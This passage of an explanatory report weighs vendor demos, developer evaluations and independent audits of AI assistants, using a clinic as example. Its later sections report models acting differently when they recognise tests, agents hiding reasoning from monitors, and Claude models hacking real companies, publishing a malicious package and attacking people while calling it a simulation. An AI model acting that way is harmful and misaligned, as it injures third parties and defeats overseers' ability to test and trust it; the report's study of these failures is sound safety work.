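Grossman's example is a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows how many are inside. He may be vague or say nothing, but he can't lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since if there were more he would have said so to get a better price. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even when it is low, so no law is needed to make him disclose it.

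The same reasoning would help the clinic if it knew the company had made 20 attempts. If the clinic saw only one success, it would assume the other 19 attempts had failed. A company with 18 successes would then show all 18, so that buyers didn't mistake it for a company with one. A company with 17 would show all 17 for the same reason, and so on down.

This works only if sellers can't get away with lying, disclosure costs nothing, and buyers notice when a seller holds something back. Milgrom points out that the last assumption is strong, because it means in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He leaves aside the case where nobody can verify how many pieces of data the seller has.

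People who see an AI demonstration usually don't know how many attempts the maker made. The clinic can't distinguish a company that made one attempt from a company that made 20 and is hiding 19, so assuming the worst would be unfair to the first. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) analyses what happens when buyers are uncertain how much data a seller has. Sellers with a lot of data and a bad product gain, because they can drop discouraging results until the rest resemble a better product's record. Sellers with good products show everything they have and still suffer from buyers' suspicion. As buyers become more certain about how much data there is, the outcome approaches full disclosure.

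Disclosing a full record of attempts also takes work, and it might show competitors what the company is developing. The audience's time is limited too. A twenty-minute sales meeting may have room for two or three observations, and Milgrom found that when a buyer can take in only a few, the seller can be expected to pick the most favourable ones.

Even when silence is easy to notice, people tend to interpret it too kindly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which senders chose whether to disclose what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. Senders predicted this fairly accurately, so they had good reason to keep quiet. Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback, and a clinic that buys an assistant once every few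 years won't get much.

Farina and colleagues also found that receivers weren't sceptical enough when senders showed nothing. When a sender had one ball and didn't show it, receivers' estimates were about 10 points too high. But senders with 10 or 50 balls to choose from almost always showed one, because they nearly always had a good one. A rule requiring every company to give a demonstration would therefore achieve little if the company could still choose which one to give.

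### Tesla, Google and Unitree

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through city streets. A caption said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the video on Twitter as evidence that "Tesla drives itself". In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said that the video showed the car stopping at a red light and accelerating at a green one, which Tesla's system couldn't do at the time (Claims Journal, 2023). According to Boing Boing (2023), the car was following a predetermined route, and human drivers intervened.

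Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what was possible, not "what was available for customers in 2016", as quoted in Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged* (2023). A company can reasonably make a film about what it hopes to build, but Tesla's caption described the car in the present tense. The Drive notes that Musk had reportedly told staff the message would be about what the car would be able to do in future. Elluswamy's testimony became public in January 2023, more than six years after the video came out. According to Boing Boing, it was the first time a Tesla employee had confirmed and explained how the company made the video.

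Google's video of December 2023 misled viewers more subtly. It seemed to show Gemini, the company's new model, talking with a person about what they were drawing and doing in front of a camera. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* reports that a footnote said Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. But there had been no spoken conversation. Google told Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, that it had given Gemini still images from the footage and typed prompts. Deseret News (2023) reports that the voice in the video was reading out prompts people had written.

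In one scene, Gemini appeared to invent a geography game. *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* (2023) explains that the user had first given it examples of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemini did then produce clues, and it could determine from still images whether the user was pointing to the right country.

Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, quotes a Google vice-president who called the video "completely real". She was partly right, since Gemini could do much of what viewers saw, but it did so under easier conditions. To recognise a gesture in live video, a system has to find the moment that matters, and here a person had already picked out the image that showed it. A viewer who expected to hold up a drawing and chat about it would have expected too much.

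In a more recent case, the Chinese company Unitree unveiled the H2-X, a humanoid robot intended for security and rescue work, on October 21, 2026. In the company's video, the robot kicks in a car door, lifts the front of a vehicle and does a flip off a platform about four metres high. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that the next day it stumbled during a kung fu demonstration at a conference in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg after a failed side flip. Unitree could have left a fall out of its video, but not out of a live demonstration. The fall doesn't show that Unitree faked the video, and one fall is weak evidence of how often the robot falls.

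Viewers of robot videos often can't tell how much help the robot had. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small website, looked at ten videos by robot makers that October. The makers stated that the robot was acting by itself in three videos, didn't say in five, and never said when a person was steering. The site also warns that a label is only the maker's description of what the robot did.

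### What would make a demonstration informative

The simplest improvement is for the clinic to set the questions. A company that chooses the task can pick one that it knows even a poor assistant will get right, in which case a success has a ratio close to 1. Staff could use questions from last month's patients. Some of these should be questions that a good assistant would answer correctly without a warning, to catch an assistant that marks everything as doubtful.

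The company could also announce its attempts beforehand, so that it can't quietly discard the failures. This is less useful if the company has rehearsed a question until the assistant gets it right every time, because it can then announce an attempt with little risk of failure. Announcements are therefore most useful when an outsider sets the task and the company first sees it during the demonstration.

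If the company reports every attempt, buyers can estimate a success rate. Admitting to failures may also hurt a company less than it fears. Suppose it declares two successes and one failure. The ratio is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9, so the clinic's confidence rises to 90%. This record is as strong as one declared success and far stronger than a flawless clip chosen from 20 attempts. But it is hard to check that the list is complete, and Gao notes that this is harder than checking that the results on it are real. The same problem applies to published test scores, since a company can leave some of those out too.

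Public access shows more, because thousands of people will ask questions that the company didn't choose, and the company can't withdraw the answers. The answers that spread online are still a selection, since astonishing successes and ridiculous mistakes spread faster than ordinary answers. The clinic would learn more about ordinary answers from its own trials.

Even without any of these changes, the clinic can ask the company how many attempts it made and whether staff may set the next question. If the company won't answer, the clinic knows that it is withholding something, as Grossman's and Milgrom's argument requires. Suppose 80 in 100 companies with a good assistant would agree to a live test on the clinic's questions, but only 20 in 100 with a poor one would. A refusal would lower the clinic's confidence that the assistant is good from 50% to 20%. Some confidence would remain because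 a company might have an innocent reason to refuse, such as a shortage of staff to run the test. Agreement would raise it to 80%, and a success on the first question would then raise it to 97%. The clinic should also ask for the number of attempts in writing and make it part of the contract, so that the company has something to lose if the number is false.

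## What do a developer's own evaluations establish?

The company's test report is the clinic's third piece of evidence. The report covers many questions, while the demonstration covered only one, and it gives a failure rate. But the company chose the questions, the version of the assistant, its tools and instructions, the number of attempts, the pass mark and which results to publish. Each choice can greatly change the reported failure rate, even if the report is accurate.

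### What to test, and on which version

Suppose the assistant flags 95% of its unreliable answers about adult doses but only 60% of those about children's. If nine in ten of the unreliable answers in the company's test are about adults, the company will report that the assistant flags 91.5% of them (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%). At a clinic where half of the unreliable answers are about children, it will flag only 77.5%. The mismatch need not be deliberate, since whoever assembled the test may have found more questions about adults in old exam papers.

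The report may also give only the assistant's accuracy, which doesn't tell the clinic how often it flags its errors.

Developers like tests that a computer can mark, because they are easy to run thousands of times. Models that tie on such tests can perform very differently on other work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. None of the six met the standard on any task. Epoch found that the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Questions with one correct answer hardly test for these faults.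 Epoch chose its tasks too, and a firm that does different work might rank the models differently, as might the clinic, whose work differs from both Epoch's and that of the people who write benchmarks.

A test result also may not apply to the version people use. When Meta launched its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version", but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. An attentive reader could have learned this from Meta's announcement. The clinic might get no such warning if the company tested its largest model but sells a cheaper one, or updates the assistant a month after the test.

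### Tools, prompts and attempts

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified the perfect score, so false reporting does not explain the gap.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A buyer who compared 100% with 79% would conclude that OpenAI's model was well ahead, but comparing the two standard runs would put it behind. Either set-up is defensible. The adapted one shows what the model can do with suitable software around it, which many customers will build. Clinic staff typing into a plain chat window won't, so they should look for the score from the set-up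 closest to theirs.

The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. Suppose an assistant has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If the company scores one attempt per question, the result is 70%. This is the relevant score for a nurse treating a sick child, because she asks once. If the company makes five attempts and requires at least three to be right, the result is 84%. If one right answer in five is enough, the result is 99.8%. Real gains are smaller, because assistants tend to repeat their mistakes. Research papers usually label these methods, but sales brochures can easily omit the label.

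A developer can also take the same test many times with slightly different models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test variants privately and list only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Scores based on votes are partly luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the scores differed by 17 points.

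If luck typically moves a score by about 10 points in either direction, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will score about 20 points above its true level on average. The actual variants weren't all equally good. Testing many variants and releasing the best is ordinary product development, but the company could remove the inflation by collecting new votes on the winner and publishing only the score from those votes.

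### Pass marks and what to print

The company also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose the assistant gets 40 doses wrong in the company's test, 10 of them by more than a fifth and 30 by less. It flags 9 of the 10 large errors and 12 of the 30 small ones. The assistant therefore flags 90% of its mistakes if the company counts only the large errors, and 53% if the company counts all 40. A pharmacist could defend either rule for most drugs, but small errors matter for a few, such as some blood thinners.

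Finally, the company decides what to publish. The experiments on disclosure found that buyers tend to be too trusting about what a seller leaves out. Besides a failed test, the company could leave out the separate figure for children, the margin of error, or a sentence in which the testers said they weren't sure.

If each of the six choices slightly favours the company, together they can make the published failure rate much too low. Suppose that in conditions like the clinic's, the assistant fails to flag 40% of its unreliable answers, and each choice removes a quarter of the remaining misses from the results. The published figure will be 0.4 × 0.75^6, or about 7%. Each choice might satisfy a sceptical colleague, and the company could arrive at this figure without anyone intending it.

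### The February report

People outside a company rarely compare what it published with what it knew. Anthropic's Risk Reports are an exception. In these reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its own models. One section covers whether the models could automate research and development, including building better AI. If they could, new models might arrive faster than anyone could check them.

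The February 2026 report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a review of that section and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Sample size matters because a small survey can miss a substantial minority. If a company asks 15 employees whether a model could replace a researcher, there is a 5% chance that all 15 will say no even when 18% of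 the whole staff think it could.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. This looks more careless than deliberate, but authors are least likely to notice mistakes that favour their own conclusions. More seriously, METR said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and dangerously, well before automating it completely.

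Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but other evidence had since come in. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Someone who believed the February report at the time therefore held a true belief on inadequate grounds, much like the user who trusts a good model because of its attractive interface.

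METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had some effect. METR published a second version alongside the first to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14 and covering the period to July 15, lists a new threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. Cotra (2026) explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than, for instance, from buying more chips.

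The public text said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader would naturally infer that the company had measured the speed-up and found it was clearly less than twofold.

Anthropic had also written a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

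The public sentence was probably true given Anthropic's own estimate. If the best estimate is a little under 2 and more likely too high than too low, the chance that the real figure exceeds 2 is below 50%, but it could be 40%. Someone who read only "not yet" might have put it at 5%, which is a serious difference for a threshold meant to give early warning. To create that difference, Anthropic only had to say that its estimate was below the threshold and leave out how close it was, without altering any number.

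In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR based these judgments on the private version of the risk report and a great deal of other internal data. The public cannot see most of what METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the larger study published the same day.

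Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic said in its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on November 10, the company said it had met it. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

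That wording makes it hard to say whether the August text was wrong. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes the current pace, but the threshold also covers the expected pace. A company could be at 1.9 in July and expect to pass 2 by autumn. It would then have met its threshold, even though its statement about July was true. To judge whether this happened, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic expected in August. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by November 6, when she wrote.

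The August report has a reasonable defence. METR's larger study estimated the pace in October, three months after the period the report covers, and Anthropic may have sped up in between. The estimate is also very uncertain. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team settled on about twice the earlier pace, but said that 1.3 times or three times wouldn't have surprised them. Anthropic also showed METR the private wording, which is how outsiders know about it.

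METR's estimate also depended on its assumptions. Part of it used an index that combines many benchmark scores, and in METR's main analysis those scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted about equally well.

The choice of models also affected the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic system card reported a speed-up of about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. With only the public models, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump in the spring and otherwise kept its old pace, and only someone with access to the unreleased models could rule that out.

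Even METR's result lost a qualification in news coverage. METR had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that the company is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

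### Why developers' tests still count

The best argument for developers' evaluations is that developers can see more than anyone else. The August report covers Model 2, which Anthropic had kept for internal use. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it was probably the best model in the world at the time. No outsider could have tested it without the company's help, and few outsiders would have known to ask for that help.

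But a developer's access to its own test records helps only if someone reviews them. In 2026 Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had accidentally connected to the internet. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar says that, by the company's own account, the first incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had the records throughout, but didn't begin to review them until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

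Access is therefore a strong reason to take a developer seriously when it reports that something went wrong, because it probably knows. It's a much weaker reason to believe a report that nothing went wrong, since the developer may not have looked, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better during it. Access also doesn't affect whether the developer will share what it sees. In August, Anthropic knew more about its own speed-up than anyone else did, but it gave the public the less informative sentence.

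Developers also publish results that embarrass them. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* comes from Anthropic's own August Risk Report, which disclosed that this had gone on for eleven months. In the same report, Anthropic gave itself a worse safety rating than in February and admitted that it had run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, changed his mind after reading this one. He called it a moderately positive update overall, provided that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst.

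Such admissions are easy to believe, but they are weaker evidence that the rest of the report is equally frank. The document that discloses the eleven months without filters also contains the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2". A developer can evidently be candid about past lapses without giving a full account of a figure close to a threshold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither, which speaks well of the company on this occasion. But readers would never have seen a vetoed review, so they can't tell from the published ones how often Anthropic lets a review appear unredacted.

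The company also sets the thresholds and can change them. Mowshowitz found the new wording of the AI research threshold harder to follow than the old but acceptable. He was more worried about the biological weapons threshold, which now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. He expects a developer to find a way to change a threshold, or ignore the crossing, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he's right, a company's claim that a model is below its threshold mostly reflects the company's judgment and deserves the same weight as that judgment.

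The last argument is that a company that makes false claims can lose customers and be sued. The consequences are most serious in documents like Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed under the Securities Act of 1933. That law lets investors sue over a registration statement that misstates an important fact or omits one that readers need to avoid being misled. The risk of such consequences may explain the franker wording of November, but research may also have sped up since the summer, and METR was about to publish.

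Fear of being caught lying makes a favourable report stronger evidence for the clinic, but it doesn't stop companies from making convenient choices about the test. Suppose that 90 in 100 companies with a good assistant would publish a report this favourable. Without any penalty for lying, 60 in 100 companies with a bad one would too, 30 by inventing figures and 30 by making convenient choices. The report would then raise the clinic's confidence that the assistant is good from 50% to only 60%. If the law and the company's reputation deter everyone who would invent figures, the other 30 remain, and confidence rises to 75%, as in the clinic's original estimate.

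Fear of a lawsuit won't raise the clinic's confidence much further, because the remaining 30 companies haven't said anything false. A commitment to publish the questions, model version, set-up, number of attempts and pass mark before running the test, and then to report every result, might raise it more. Perhaps only 10 in 100 companies with a bad assistant could still produce such a report, in which case the ratio would be 9 and the clinic could be 90% confident.

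## What does a test show if the model can tell it is being tested?

Even if the company publishes its questions, set-up and pass mark in advance and then reports every result, the clinic learns only how the assistant behaved during the test. If the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test, an honest report can still mislead the clinic about how the assistant behaves in ordinary use.

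A model can behave differently in a test without scheming. Test questions often read like exam questions, with every relevant detail in a tidy order, and training may have made the model more careful with text like that. It might then flag a doubtful dose in the test but not when a nurse types half a sentence between patients.

Outside testers face the same problem. They, rather than the company, can choose the questions and decide to publish bad results, but their evidence still comes from the model's behaviour, so even an outside test isn't fully independent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its own tests of Claude models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment. The model had often said it might be in a test, and the evaluator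 therefore considered its own results unreliable. According to Ivanov, the evaluator was Apollo Research and the model was Claude Opus 4.6.

### What a pass is worth

In this example, an assistant is sound if it flags its unreliable answers in ordinary use, and unsound if it doesn't. Suppose a sound assistant passes the test 98% of the time, while an unsound one passes 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test and always passes when it does.

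If the unsound assistant never recognises the test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 98/20, or 4.9, and raises the clinic's confidence from 50% to 83%. If it recognises the test 90% of the time and always passes when it does, its overall pass rate is 92% (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 20%). The ratio then falls to 98/92, or about 1.07, and a pass raises the clinic's confidence only to 52%.

| Share of tests an unsound assistant recognises | Chance that it passes | Clinic's confidence after a pass | Clinic's confidence after a failure |
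|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 83% | 2% |
| 25% | 40% | 71% | 3% |
| 50% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| 90% | 92% | 52% | 20% |

Running more tests helps less if the assistant can recognize them. If it never recognized a test, ten passes in a row would make the clinic almost certain that it is sound. If it recognized tests 90% of the time, ten passes would raise the clinic's confidence only to 65%, and that assumes it had an independent chance of missing the signs each time. If all ten tests share a format that gives them away, ten passes leave the clinic's confidence roughly where it started.

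A failure is still informative even if the assistant recognizes tests 90% of the time. An unsound assistant would then fail 8% of the time and a sound one 2%, so a failure lowers the clinic's confidence that the assistant is sound to 20%.

These figures depend on the assistant suspecting a test more often during tests than during ordinary work. If it suspected a test in 90% of its ordinary work too, it would behave just as well there, and the 92% would be an accurate forecast. So the clinic needs to know how well the model can tell tests from real use, not just how often it suspects a test while taking one.

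### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this in 2025. They showed nine leading models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the set contained 1,000 records from 61 sources and that the best model scored 0.83. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. On records of models carrying out longer tasks with tools, the best score was 0.95. (A score of 0.83 doesn't mean that the model recognises 83% of tests.)

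Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve models and 746 records, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model they tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Needham and colleagues had chosen their five questions to suit GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues found that a fixed set like that can understate another model's score by up to 0.08. Every model rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini, so some of the apparent skill at spotting tests may be a reaction to writing style.

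Both studies asked the models directly, and the question itself raises the suspicion of a test. UK AISI has looked at what a model considers without being asked. In a test the institute ran before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

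The 96% figure shouldn't go straight into the clinic's table, because considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure doesn't show how often the model considers it in ordinary work. But a model may also be aware of a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on models that don't write out their reasoning. Those models mentioned being in a test less than 1% of the time, but they didn't obviously behave as though they were unaware of it.

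### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic asks its models to do this in its constitution. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change how strongly a model suspects a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

At least some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues altered a model's internal activity and shifted its behaviour towards what it would do in ordinary use. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and gives its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching.

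The size of the effect in current models is much less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the system card for Mythos 5.2 for giving neither the size nor the direction of the effect. The card reports that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit records, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A judge model reached this figure by scoring an investigation of the model's internal activity. If all of those choices had turned a failure into a pass, the clinic's confidence after a pass would be 64% instead of 83%. But some of the choices may have been trivial, and others may have made the behaviour worse, because a model that thinks a situation isn't real may also think its actions can't hurt anyone.

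METR faced this uncertainty when it reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, which assesses the danger from harmful actions the model might take against its makers' intentions. METR read two versions, dated February 11 and March 3, 2026. Its main disagreement, in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was about how sensitive the alignment tests were. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests' results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour they had missed, so there could be more that remained undetected. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

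### Real systems mistaken for a test

The clearest view of how models behave outside a true test came by accident. In the misconfigured cybersecurity tests of 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems after being told they had no internet access. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents on September 9.

In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a fictional company's secret. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their software, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing all this as a simulation.

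Anthropic at first largely accepted that reasoning, and said in July that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, while the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident.

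The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, adding evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the added evidence. When a message stated flatly that the host was on the public internet, the model always gave up its original route to the upload, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to complete the upload.

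An internal research model reacted similarly. When researchers replayed its run from the point where it had recognised a real company's name, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. It backed off every time when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the environment was real, and never when the inserted sentence described the environment as simulated. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise gave it permission. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%.

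So a model's stated belief that it is in a test is a poor guide to what it would do if it believed otherwise. This matters for how testers interpret bad results. When Mythos 5 broke into a computer during a game, it either confused the game with reality or acted as if it had. The break-in therefore can't be defended as harmless by comparing it to robbing a bank in a video game. People who do that are no danger to real banks because they know the difference.

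UK AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July, when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since such mentions explained little of the model's behaviour.

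Good results from newer models are harder to interpret, because improved training and greater awareness of being tested would produce the same scores. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly saying that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are more aware of being in a test.

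The clinic can't conclude much about doses from this, because the models were working on hacking exercises without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products. But Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 before release also didn't show that it would behave this badly. None of them included an exercise that both mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

### Getting better evidence

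The obvious remedy is to make tests more like real work. UK AISI built on Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, to simulate a coding assistant working inside an AI company. It found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this simulation than in Petri. The institute also ran tasks from its staff's real use through the simulation, to find out whether the task or the artificial surroundings made models suspicious. OpenAI, which also worries that models recognise its tests, removes identifying details from recent real conversations and sees how a new model handles them. A clinic can easily collect real questions, and it is probably better to leave in a nurse's abbreviations and typing errors.

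Realistic tests may not stay convincing for long, since newer models have been better at telling tests from real use. Apollo Research (2026) also expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have noticed a test. If models mention suspicions less often, the test could therefore have become more convincing, or the models could still suspect a test without saying so.

Developers could also report results separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion. Suppose an assistant passes 92 of 100 runs. If it suspected a test in 90 of them and passed them all, it passed only 2 of the other 10, and that result would matter much more to the clinic than the 92%. The comparison would be imperfect because the runs that arouse suspicion may also be the strangest or the hardest. It also depends on sorting the runs correctly, which is one reason to examine a model's internal activity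 as well as its words.

Evidence from real use avoids much of this difficulty because the patients and consequences are real, whatever the model suspects. But it arrives only after people have taken the risk, and a few weeks without reported harm are reassuring only if somebody would have noticed the harm. METR relied partly on such a period when it judged Opus 4.6. In January 2026, before that model's release, an early version had broken into an outside organisation's systems during one of the misconfigured exercises and read someone's personal information. Anthropic didn't find the break-in until August, after its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed it. This doesn't show that METR was wrong about the released version, but it does show that a break-in can go unnoticed for months.

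## What kind of independent access would justify trust?

The clinic's evidence is weak for several separate reasons, and each of them suggests a condition that a better check should meet.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist with no ties to the company checks whether the assistant flags its unreliable answers. The company has unavoidably shaped the assistant by training it, but it must not be able to control her result, either by making a bad assistant pass or by stopping her from counting a failure. If the assistant can recognise her questions as a test, it may control the result itself.

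Her test must also give a different result if the claim is false. A high accuracy score isn't enough, since an accurate assistant may never give warnings. She needs questions hard enough to make it go wrong, because if it answers all 200 correctly, she learns nothing about whether it flags its errors. If it gets 40 wrong and flags all 40, it might still miss 7% of its errors, since an assistant with that miss rate has about a 5% chance of flagging 40 in a row.

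She should choose the questions, preferably from recent patients, and keep them from the company until the test. She would need new ones next time, because the company could train the assistant on the old ones.

An independent check must be recent and cover the version of the system in use. Suppose a test raises a clinic's confidence in one version of an AI assistant from 50% to 90%. If there is a 20% chance that the company now serves a different version, in which the clinic's confidence is still 50%, its confidence in the assistant it uses is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. After a year and several updates, the chance of a different version might be 50%, and confidence would be 70%.

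Finally, the auditor must be free to publish what she finds. Suppose a good assistant passes an audit like hers 90% of the time and a bad one passes 20% of the time. One published pass then raises the clinic's confidence that the assistant is good from 50% to 82%. But if the company can hire five auditors and suppress any report it dislikes, a bad assistant gets at least one pass 67% of the time, and a published pass raises the clinic's confidence only to 60%. The clinic therefore needs to know about every audit that began, whatever its result.

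### What each kind of access can settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by what an auditor can see and do. With *black-box* access, she can only send queries and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. *White-box* access includes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), its internal activity and the ability to train it further. *Outside-the-box* access covers the model's history, including its training data, documentation and internal test results.

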